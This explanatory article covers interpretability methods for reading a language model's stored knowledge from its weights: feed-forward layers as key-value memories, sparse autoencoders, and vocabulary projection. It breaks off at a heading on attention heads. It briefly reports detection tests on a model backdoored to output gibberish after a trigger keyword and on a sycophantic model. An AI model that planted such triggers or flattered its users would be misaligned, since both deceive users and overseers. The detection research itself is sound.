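# Reading a neural network's stored knowledge from its weights without input data

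## Weights, activations and what it means to read without inputs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights on many examples until the network's outputs are good enough, and the weights are then fixed. Whatever a language model has learned about French grammar or the capital of Ecuador must be stored in its weights, because only they carry what it learned from one use to the next. Interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute, mostly relies instead on activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from a particular input and that change with each input.

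*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that the weights, together with the architecture (the fixed plan of which numbers get multiplied with which), fully specify what a network will do on every possible input. No set of test inputs does that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A list of knowledge compiled from chosen inputs has some of the same problem. But a full specification can still be hard to learn from. The bytes of a compiled program fully specify the program, yet most people learn nothing by looking at them. How much of a usable list of knowledge can anyone get out of the weights, and how much of that process relies on inputs after all?

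### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token that arrives. That row becomes the starting value of the residual stream: a vector at each token position, *d* numbers long, which every layer reads from and adds to. One layer makes two additions:

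x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the components. This lets researchers break a prediction down into the contributions of each part. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the next token comes from those with high scores.

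These two lines leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. Barez and colleagues also leave it out, on the grounds that most of it can be folded into neighbouring weights. But the scale factor depends on the input, so a small part of the computation can't be read from the weights alone.

Attention heads carry information between token positions. Each head has a query and a key matrix, which determine how strongly one position draws on another, and a value and an output matrix, which determine what it takes from there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, multiply each pair to get W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. Both products can be computed from the weights alone, but computing the attention pattern, meaning how much each word in a given sentence draws on each other word, also requires the input text.

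The feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of many neurons, usually far more than *d*. A plain neuron has two weight vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*. It computes one number,

s = σ(k · x)

and adds s·v to the residual stream. Here σ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. In the usual shorthand the neuron "reads" the direction *k* and "writes" the direction *v*, and the names come from a view of these pairs as entries in a memory. Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use gated neurons, which have a second reading vector *g*, so that

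s = σ(g · x) × (k · x)

According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), *g* controls whether the neuron fires, and *k* determines whether the result is positive or negative. Working out what a gated neuron does from its weights therefore requires interpreting three vectors.

### Features that share space

A neuron has thousands of weights, which are the same on every input, and one activation *s*, which varies from token to token. Some neurons represent a single concept, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

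For this reason, researchers look for features instead of neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, very often a direction in practice, whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects whether the model expresses it. Because this definition is about activations, a direction in the weights that never shows up in a run would not qualify.

The leading explanation for why unrelated concepts end up in one neuron is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in very small networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. If the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, they are 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is on, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and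 the two far features read −0.81, which a ReLU turns into zero. The 0.31 is interference, and a small threshold removes it. But when features 1 and 3 are on together, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which is off, reads 0.62, so a threshold can no longer separate the features that are on from those that are off. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that two of them seldom occur at once. This is broadly true of most things a language model has to know about, since the same token rarely involves, for example, both Quito and date formats.

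Superposition makes both activations and weights harder to interpret. An activation vector mixes all the features that are active at once, and a weight vector used for one feature also overlaps with unrelated features.

The standard remedy on the activation side is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It computes a list of feature activations *a* from *x*, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them, and training minimises

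‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term grows when the copy is bad, and the second grows when too many features are on at once. Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times *d* as the typical size of the dictionary. The dictionary is learned from activations on some corpus, so its contents depend on what that corpus made the model do. This is true even though the finished dictionary resembles a static inventory of the model, in that it is a fixed list of directions that anyone can download.

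### How much data a method uses

It helps to sort methods by what they consume.

Strictly data-free methods use only the weights and the tokenizer. They can run calculations on the weights, but they use no text and never run the model. Examples include ranking the rows of a weight matrix by size and multiplying a neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neuron promotes.

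Weight-based methods with data try to explain the weights, but use text or runs of the model to find the parts, label them or test them. For example, one technique that Avrahamy and colleagues use as a baseline splits a neuron's weight vector into the SAE features that line up with it best, and those features came from activations. Avrahamy and colleagues call their own method, ROTATE, data-free, and its central step does split a weight vector without running the model. To describe the resulting pieces in words, however, they gave a language model both the top 50 vocabulary tokens for each piece and the passages that activated it most, out of 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They also used activations throughout their tests of whether the pieces match the neuron's behaviour. Using data in these ways is reasonable, since a test that never runs the model could hardly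 show that a reading of its weights is right about what it does. But a label written with the help of activating passages is not evidence that the weights alone would have yielded it.

Activation-based methods explain the numbers a network computes when it runs on an input. In causal tracing, for example, researchers add noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle" in a prompt until the model stops answering "Seattle", then restore internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

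Much of the work described as reading weights belongs with the weight-based methods that use data, and the categories are easily confused. For example, in November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large language model, could "natively" read the raw weights of small networks and say what each had learned to do. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, passes on a complaint by the blogger Matthew Honnibal that this description covered very different set-ups. In three experiments, Astra worked from raw weights alone. In all the experiments on language models, it was also given Python and, for one model, runs of the network. Of these two additions, only the runs break the standard above.

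The difference also shows in the results. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), another replication, tabulates the original experiments. In one, Astra had to pick out a sycophantic language model, one that habitually flatters its user. It failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but was right on all three pairs when it had a tool for inspecting attention. The same table shows that Astra also succeeded without such help in naming the training language (Python, English or romanised Japanese) of three small models from their middle layers, with the embedding and unembedding matrices removed.

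A reading made without input data can still draw on outside knowledge. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run anything. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures in ten classes, Claude correctly found that the output weights fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still used the weights to find the two groups at their new positions. But it took the class names from memory, in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every pair of classes it named was wrong.

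### What belongs on the list, and two ways to get it wrong

"Stored knowledge" can mean at least three things, some easier to find than others. A word association is a tendency for one token to raise the score of another, as "Space" does for "Needle". A fact is more than an association, because a model that knows the Space Needle is in Seattle should be able to give that answer to differently worded questions. A procedure is a way of working something out. In a network that Astra wrote to play the arcade game Breakout, two units register the ball's direction, another four work out which column it will come down in, and the next layer steers the paddle there. An association might be visible in a single weight vector, but this procedure is not visible in any single unit. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate the network into ordinary code from its weights and the rules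 of the game, without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This was an unusually easy case, since Astra had composed the network from a plan and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all weights nonzero.

An inventory of a model's knowledge can omit something the model has learned or list something it has not. Goworek and colleagues found both errors when they gave Astra the weights of a network they had trained to play Whac-A-Mole. Astra identified the game and its three-by-three grid of holes, but it missed that the network whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action (an omission) and wrongly supposed that the network collects moles by stepping on them (a false entry). In another test, they gave Astra two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish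 after a certain keyword. Astra identified the tampered model in all ten runs, but it mistook a handful of rare tokens for the trigger. Those tokens had probably affected the weights because they appeared in the gibberish. Ahmed reports a clearer false entry from a network that classifies satellite photographs. One of the network's features fires most on trees, but Claude labelled the output which that feature favours "frog".

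Zhang and colleagues note that if a data set doesn't elicit a behaviour, the components responsible for it stay inactive. Activation-based lists therefore omit these components.

A toy network illustrates the trade-off. Its residual stream has five coordinates. The first two stand for Paris and Quito, the last two stand for France and Ecuador, and no token or component ever writes to the third. The network has three plain ReLU neurons with no bias. When the token "Paris" arrives, the stream starts as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Neuron A has the key (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so its activation is 1, and it adds its value (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The stream is now (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), which represents both Paris and France. Neuron B does the same for Quito and Ecuador. Neuron C reads the third coordinate and writes France. The network is then run on a large corpus in which "Quito" does not occur.

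| Neuron | Reads | Writes | Activation on this corpus | Visible in the weights | Can ever operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris | France | 1 whenever "Paris" occurs | yes | yes |
| B | Quito | Ecuador | always 0 | yes | yes |
| C | unused coordinate | France | always 0 | yes | no |

Only A shows up in the activations, so a list made from them omits B. All three neurons are visible in the weights, but a list made from the weights one neuron at a time includes C, which is a false entry if the list is meant to record what the model knows. B and C also look the same in the activations, since both are silent throughout, while A and C look the same in the value weights because both write France at full strength.

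Each list can be corrected. Adding "Quito" to the corpus reveals B, but someone has to think of adding it. Removing C requires no data, but it does require looking at more than one neuron. The third entry is zero in every token's embedding and in every neuron's value, so C's activation is always σ(0), which is 0. This check takes a few seconds in the toy model. A real residual stream has no coordinate that is always zero like this, because embeddings, heads and neurons all write along overlapping directions. Determining whether any text could push k · x above zero for a given neuron is hard, because the answer depends on the whole network.

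Trained networks also contain cases like C, though most are less pronounced. In the game networks of Goworek and colleagues, each first-layer weight corresponds to one square of the board and one kind of object. If that object never appeared on that square during training, the weight was never updated and kept its small random starting value. A weight's size is therefore a clue to whether training used it, and Astra's readings fit that pattern. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, stopped after only ten million training steps, used six of the nine holes. Astra listed exactly those six, but wrongly guessed that the game was a treasure hunt.

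## Feed-forward layers as key–value memories

In the toy network, neuron A works like an entry in a lookup table: its key matches "Paris" and its value writes "France". If every neuron in a language model worked this way, anyone could compile an inventory by listing what each key matches and what each value adds. The inventory would cover much of the model, because feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters (8*d*² per layer, against 4*d*² for attention), as Geva, Schuster and colleagues note in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Other researchers had already noticed that these layers resemble a memory, and Geva and her colleagues examined what the memories contain.

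### From matrix product to memory

Without its bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here the rows of K and V are the keys and values of all the neurons, and f is their non-linear function. The first product and f give each neuron's memory coefficient, m_i = f(x·k_i), which is its activation under another name. Multiplying the list of coefficients by V then scales each value by its coefficient and adds them all up:

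FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n

A neural memory, an older design for networks that store and retrieve items, has almost the same formula:

MN(x) = softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

The softmax makes all the coefficients positive and makes them add up to 1. If a layer has three keys whose products with x are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output of the neural memory is therefore a weighted average of the values, and one coefficient can grow only if others shrink. In a transformer, each coefficient depends only on its own key, so hundreds can be large at once.

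This algebra also holds for a layer of random numbers, so whether the keys and values of a trained layer contain anything a person could read is an empirical question.

In theory, a feed-forward layer can store a table of word pairs that anyone could read in full from its weights, without data. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) constructs such a layer, with one neuron for each token in the vocabulary. The key of the neuron for token *t* is *t*'s embedding. Its value is the sum, over all tokens *u*, of log π(u|t) times the unembedding vector of *u*, where π(u|t) is the probability that *u* follows *t* in the training data. Wang and Sato assume that all these vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another. When the input is *t*, its own key then gives a coefficient of about 1 and the other keys give about 0. Multiplying the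 value by the unembedding matrix returns the log probabilities, so a token that follows *t* one time in ten gets log 0.1, or about −2.3. The model that Geva and colleagues studied can't have this design, because it has only 65,536 feed-forward neurons for a vocabulary of 267,744 words.

### What the keys respond to

That model has 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Geva and colleagues drew ten keys at random from each layer. For each of the 160 keys, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training set (for "I love dogs", the prefixes are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs"). Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each key and wrote down every pattern that at least three of those prefixes shared.

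The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one key in the first layer responds to prefixes that end in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 more of the patterns were semantic. One key in the last layer responds to prefixes about television shows, even though they share little wording. In a test on 1,600 further keys, removing the last word of a prefix changed the coefficient less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with this difference.

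The paper lists all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5, and they show how rough such a description can be. Twenty-one end in "press", whether the sentence is about pressing a button, a press conference or a wrestling move. One is about news and doesn't contain the word. The other three fit neither pattern, and two end in "switched".

Each of these descriptions came from running the model over its entire training set and having a person read the results, not from the weights alone. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *MemoryLLM*. They also object that a key in the middle of a model receives a residual-stream vector rather than words. Attention and the earlier layers have mixed information from the whole context into that vector, so there is no fixed list of inputs to match the key against. They avoided this problem by training new models whose feed-forward layers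 read only token embeddings, but the problem remains for existing models. In the new models, the possible inputs to these layers are the vocabulary, so one can calculate every key's response to every token in advance.

The 25 prefixes are also the ones that activate a memory most strongly, so a pattern that fits them may not fit the memory's other activations. In the same measurements, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer. The average memory is therefore active on at least a tenth of all inputs, or at least ten million positions in this training set.

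### What the values add

Reading a value takes much less. Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output embedding matrix E and applied a softmax,

p_i = softmax(v_i·E)

which gives a probability for each word in the vocabulary. On a real input the coefficient m_i makes this distribution more or less peaked, but as long as m_i is positive it can't change the order of the words. The ranking is therefore a property of the weights, and computing it needs no text. (In the gated neurons of newer models the coefficient can be negative, which turns the ranking upside down.)

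If a neuron is a memory in the full sense, its value should favour whatever usually follows the pattern that its key detects. Geva and colleagues tested this by taking the prefix that most activated each key and comparing the next word in the text with the value's top word. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched, possibly because the early layers don't yet encode words in the form that the output matrix decodes. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary would be right 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related. But a uniform guess is a weak baseline, because a value that favours a common word will sometimes match by chance, whatever its key detects. Even in the best layers, more than 96% of the memories failed the test, though it was strict, using only one prefix and one top word for each memory.

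Some values predicted the next word well. For example, one value in layer 15 has "part" as its top word, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 values with the most sharply peaked distributions, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these 100 values, the top word followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. Peak height depends only on the weights, so it offers a rough, data-free way to find memories that are likely to predict a specific word.

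Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked for less. Perhaps a value doesn't predict one next word but makes a whole family of words more likely. The score that memory *i* adds to word *w* is

m_i × (e_w · v_i)

where e_w is the output embedding of *w*. They call e_w · v_i the static score, since it is the same for every input, and m_i the dynamic coefficient. This divides the memory's effect into a part that comes from the weights and a part that only a run of the model can supply. (A positive score doesn't guarantee that *w* becomes more probable. The softmax at the end divides by a total over all words, so *w* gains only if its score beats a weighted average of the others.)

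This time the annotators saw no text, only the 30 top-scoring tokens of each value, and they looked for patterns that at least four tokens shared. They covered 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from a 12-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and took 8.5 minutes per value on average. The top tokens of one GPT-2 value include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The annotators fitted 55% of the Wikipedia model's tokens to some pattern, and 37% of GPT-2's. They were also given the top tokens of random vectors with the same average and spread, and the figures were 23% and 16%, so people evidently find patterns in meaningless lists too. The relative gap is wider for patterns of meaning alone, which covered 25% of the tokens for GPT-2's values and 4% for the random vectors. Geva and colleagues think that their figures are too low, because tokens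 are often rare words or fragments and are hard to judge without context.

An experiment on toxic language gives better evidence that such readings are right about what the values do. The researchers looked through the top tokens of GPT-2's values for coherent sets of harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes. They chose ten of these values and held their coefficients at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while blocking a list of banned words lowered it only to 46.9%. Holding the coefficients at 3 also raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) from 21.7 to 25.3. The researchers found the values by reading weights, and ran the model only to set the strength of the intervention and test it. When an automatic toxicity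 grader, rather than a person, chose the ten values from their top tokens, the share fell only to 52.7%.

### Hundreds of memories at once

A layer's prediction depends on both its values and their coefficients, which vary with the input, so even a well-labelled list of values doesn't determine what the layer will predict. For example, one memory might add 3 to "tea", 2 to "coffee" and 0 to "juice", while another adds 0 to "tea", 2 to "coffee" and 3 to "juice". If both coefficients are 1, the totals are 3, 4 and 3, so "coffee" has the highest total even though it is neither memory's top word. If the first coefficient is 3 and the second is 1, the totals are 9, 8 and 3, and "tea" has the highest total.

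Geva and colleagues ran the Wikipedia model on 4,000 prefixes it had not seen in training. In each layer, the top word differed from that of every one of the layer's 4,096 memories for at least about 68% of the prefixes. When a memory's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Very common patterns may therefore have a memory of their own, while most predictions come from combinations of memories.

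Geva and colleagues' 2022 results also show that adding up memories people can read separately produces a vector they mostly can't read. When annotators read the top tokens of whole-layer outputs instead of single values, the share that fitted a concept other than punctuation and very common words dropped from 55% to 20% in the Wikipedia model and from 37% to 12% in GPT-2. The whole-layer shares are about as low as those for random vectors.

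The layers also combine with one another. In about a third of cases, the word that the Wikipedia model outputs is already the top candidate after the bottom few layers, and later layers mostly leave it in place. When a feed-forward layer changes the top candidate, the new one is rarely the layer's own top word and more often a word that neither the layer nor the stream ranked first. In 2020 Geva and colleagues guessed that the layers might work by veto, pushing the top candidate down so that another word could take its place.

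Their later measurements, on the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2, support the opposite account. They looked at the ten memories that contributed most to each update. When a word rose to the top and stayed there, the highest score it received from any of the ten averaged 8.5 in GPT-2. When a word lost the top place, the average score it received was close to zero, so it mostly fell because other words rose past it. The leading word did receive some strongly negative scores in the last few layers, and small groups of values, under 2% of the total, accounted for the extreme ones. The words at the top of a value's ranking are therefore usually the ones that matter for an inventory.

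### Neurons or learned features

All this work takes the single neuron as the unit, although many neurons are polysemantic and most researchers have moved on to learned features. To find out what that move had gained, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a standard set of SAE tests on the original neurons, on SAEs and on transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for a feed-forward layer, trained on activations to imitate what the layer does with its inputs. One variant of the neuron test kept only the ten most active neurons at each token and set the others to zero. The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For the score in the first row, a language model describes what a unit responds to, then uses that description to predict where the unit will be active in new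 text.

| Measure | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | SAE | Transcoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretation score | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of classifiers built on a few units | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Share of the layer's output variance reproduced | 1 (by definition) | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 (by definition) |
| Units a person could not interpret, out of 50 | 36 | 32 | 35 | 23 | not tested |

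Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer little over the original neurons, since the differences are mostly smaller than the variation between runs and layers. But the automatic interpretation scores in the last column weaken that conclusion, because the trained network's neurons score only 0.03 higher than a network with random weights, which scores 0.68, while the SAE scores 0.10 higher.

The column for the ten most active neurons suggests why results on neurons vary so much. A neuron is about as easy to describe as an SAE feature if we count it only where it is among the ten strongest. Neurons therefore seem fairly readable when they respond strongly, which is when the 2020 annotators looked at them, and less readable otherwise. But the ten strongest reproduce only 16% of the variance in the layer's output (24% in the middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), so most of the output involves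 the less readable activity.

In the later study's human ratings, about 70% of both neurons and SAE features had no clear pattern, whereas every key had a pattern in 2020. But the two studies used very different standards. In 2020, three prefixes out of 25 were enough for a pattern, while the later study's single annotator, one of its authors, looked for a clear pattern across ten texts.

Other comparisons are more clearly unfavorable to neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 50 random neurons with 50 random SAE features by hand.

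The neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts and were clearly harder to interpret, and an automated test gave the same result. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports automatic interpretation scores between 0.57 and 0.67 for neurons in small ordinary transformers, where guessing would score 0.5.

The transcoder's learned features also mostly differ from the layer's neurons. Ye and colleagues matched each value vector in the Gemma layer with the most similar output vector of the transcoder. Only 527 pairs were nearly parallel (a cosine above 0.9), which is 5.7% of the neurons and 3.2% of the transcoder's features. 41% of the neurons and 66% of the transcoder features had no counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.3. The transcoder may have split mixed neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't use, and Ye and colleagues could not tell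 which. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds more overlap and describes many transcoder features as near-copies of single neurons, with similar reading and writing directions and activations that follow the neuron's. The two papers use different criteria for a match, which may account for part of the disagreement.

Neurons work better for finding which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 neurons were enough. Holding all other neurons at their average activations barely weakened the model's preference for the correct verb form, while holding only those 200 at their averages nearly eliminated it. The same number of SAE features did no better. With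 coordinates of the layer's output vector, the researchers needed about 100 times as many units as with neurons. They suggest this is because the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons more natural units than output coordinates.

They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with a large effect, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state. These results support treating neurons as units, as any neuron-by-neuron reading of the weights must. But Arora and colleagues found the neurons by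 running the model on prompts about a behaviour they had already chosen, and they consider a reasonably complete circuit still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Groups of neurons may be better units than single ones, but the weights don't directly show which groups to read. A layer with 4,096 neurons has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible subsets, and Geva and colleagues (2022) give this exponential growth as one reason for starting with single values. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) narrows the search by recording the activations of a layer's neurons on many inputs in a matrix A and approximating A as a product ZY. Each column of Z is a weighted group of neurons, and the nonnegative entries of Y give the strength of each group on each input. The groups therefore depend on which inputs the researchers ran. Barez and colleagues report that this kind of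 factorisation performs competitively with SAEs in small tests, while systematic large-scale comparisons remain scarce.

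## Translating weights into the model's vocabulary

When Geva and colleagues multiplied feed-forward values by the output embedding matrix, nothing in the calculation depended on the vectors being values. Any weight vector *w* with *d* entries, the width of the residual stream, fits the same multiplication:

z = wU

U is the unembedding matrix, with *d* rows and one column per token. Each entry of *z* is the product of *w* with one token's column, so *z* is a list of scores over the whole vocabulary. This is vocabulary projection. Here is a model with *d* = 2 and four tokens:

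| | Monday | Friday | copper | zinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row of U | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second row of U | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| z for w = (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

The score for "Monday" is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. If *w* is the value of a neuron, the neuron promotes the two days and suppresses "zinc" when its activation is positive, and does the reverse when it is negative, so both ends of the list matter. If the four tokens started out equally likely, this neuron would make "copper" less likely even though its score is zero, because the average score is 1.5.

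The multiplication comes from the logit lens, which a blogger introduced in 2020 for looking at activations. It takes the residual stream *h* at some middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h)·U

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that this amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the model's final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. The lens needs an input because *h* is computed from one. But *h* is a sum that includes each earlier neuron's s·v, and apart from normalisation, the lens turns that term into s·(vU). The factor vU is the list of static scores that Geva and colleagues computed without any text.

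### Coordinates, size and sign

Why translate a weight vector into tokens at all, rather than study its *d* numbers directly? The individual numbers mean very little. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. Let R be a rotation. Every vector that reads or writes becomes that vector times R, and U becomes RᵀU. A neuron's input is still the same, since (xR)·(kR) = x·k, and so is the projection:

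(wR)(RᵀU) = wU

In the four-token model, a quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The weight vector (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2), and so does the column for "Monday". Their product is 1 + 4, which is 5 again. (Layer normalisation doesn't spoil this if its fixed parts are first merged into the neighbouring matrices, because a rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged.)

Two networks could therefore compute the same function even if every entry of their value vectors differed. The rotation preserves dot products between vectors, including the product of one neuron's value with another neuron's key, but that product only relates two unlabelled neurons. Tokens have labels people can read, so the vocabulary is a natural reference point for interpreting the weights.

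The size of a weight vector is also partly arbitrary. If a ReLU neuron's key doubles and its value halves, the output stays the same. Suppose the activation was 3 and the value (2, 1), so the neuron added (6, 3) to the stream. After the change, the activation is 6 and the value is (1, 0.5), so the neuron still adds (6, 3). But the projected scores have shrunk from (5, 4, 0, −3) to (2.5, 2, 0, −1.5). Their order is the same, but anyone ranking neurons by the size of their values would now place this one lower. The product of the two lengths, |k|·|v|, doesn't change, so it is a safer measure than either length alone.

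In a gated neuron, *k* can also be multiplied by a factor and *v* divided by it without changing the model, even if the factor is negative. The neuron adds σ(g·x) × (k·x) × v, so reversing the signs of both *k* and *v* has no effect. Two gated neurons that behave identically can therefore have different tokens at the top of their lists, such as "Monday" for one and "zinc" for the other, so *v* has to be interpreted together with *k*.

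Attention heads have even more freedom of this kind. Replacing W_V by W_V M and W_O by M⁻¹W_O, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the product W_V W_O unchanged. The individual columns of W_V are therefore not uniquely determined by what the head computes, so the methods below mostly read the products W_VO = W_V W_O and W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

### From values to every matrix

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection from feed-forward values to all the feed-forward and attention matrices. Values are the easy case, because they go into the stream and the stream ends at U. Keys need an argument. Suppose U′ is a matrix that undoes U, so that UU′ = I. Inserting it into a neuron's input gives

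x·k = (xU)(U′kᵀ)

The first bracket is the stream translated into token scores, so the second must be the key in the same terms, a list of how much the key responds to each token's score.

In practice, Dar and colleagues used the transpose Uᵀ instead of an exact inverse, which makes the projection of a key simply kU. People read only the top few entries in a ranking of 50,000 tokens, and with the exact inverse, those entries represented the whole vector badly. The transpose did better in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer version of the model. It also makes sense because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so kU lists the product of the key with every token's embedding. Each product is how strongly the key would respond if the stream contained that embedding and nothing else.

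The projections below use E for the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. When a model has separate input and output matrices, the choice of matrix on each side matters.

| Weights | Projection | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| Value v | vU | How much the neuron raises a token |
| Key k | kEᵀ | How strongly the key responds to a token |
| W_VO | E·W_VO·U | How much attending to one token raises another |
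| W_QK | E·W_QK·Eᵀ | How strongly one token attends to another |

Among the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 medium, Dar and colleagues picked out some whose strongest token pairs concern gender, geography, spelling or parts of words. They chose these heads by hand, so the examples don't show how common such heads are. For neurons, they found that in about 5% of key–value pairs, at least 15 of the key's top 100 tokens are also among the value's top 100. The shared topics include months, media and organs of the body. Two random sets of 100 tokens would share 0.2 tokens on average, so chance doesn't explain these overlaps. A neuron with low overlap may still be interpretable, since one that responds to "Paris" and promotes "France" would have no overlap.

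The projection also works on differences between weights. Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and projected the result. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared frequently in the feed-forward keys and in the query, key and value matrices of attention, but not in the feed-forward values or the attention output matrices. Dar and colleagues found this curious because those matrices write to the stream. One possible reason is that the retrained model had to classify reviews instead of predicting words, so its last layers no longer had to write in the direction of any token.

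The researchers also compared models that share a tokenizer but were trained separately. They used versions of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, whose training had started from different random numbers. For two such models, they projected the weight vectors of every layer, measured how well the projections of each layer in one model correlated with those of each layer in the other, and used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. Without the projection, the matching looked entirely random, as expected from the argument about rotation, because nothing in separate training makes two models use the same coordinates.

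This comparison used no text and no runs, and it is good evidence that projected weights contain something real that depends on depth. It is weaker evidence for reading top tokens. The correlations use the scores of the entire vocabulary, and two layers can correlate without either one's top 50 tokens describing what it does. (BERT also has an extra non-linear step before its output matrix, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover it.)

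In a harder test, Dar and colleagues translated the residual stream of GPT-2 medium into vocabulary scores, translated those scores back into the coordinates of the smaller GPT-2, and fed the result to the three of its layers that had been trained on film reviews. If both models work in a common vocabulary space, this hybrid should classify reviews without further training. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the other eight did not do significantly better than guessing, which gives 50%.

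### Attention heads as tables of token pairs

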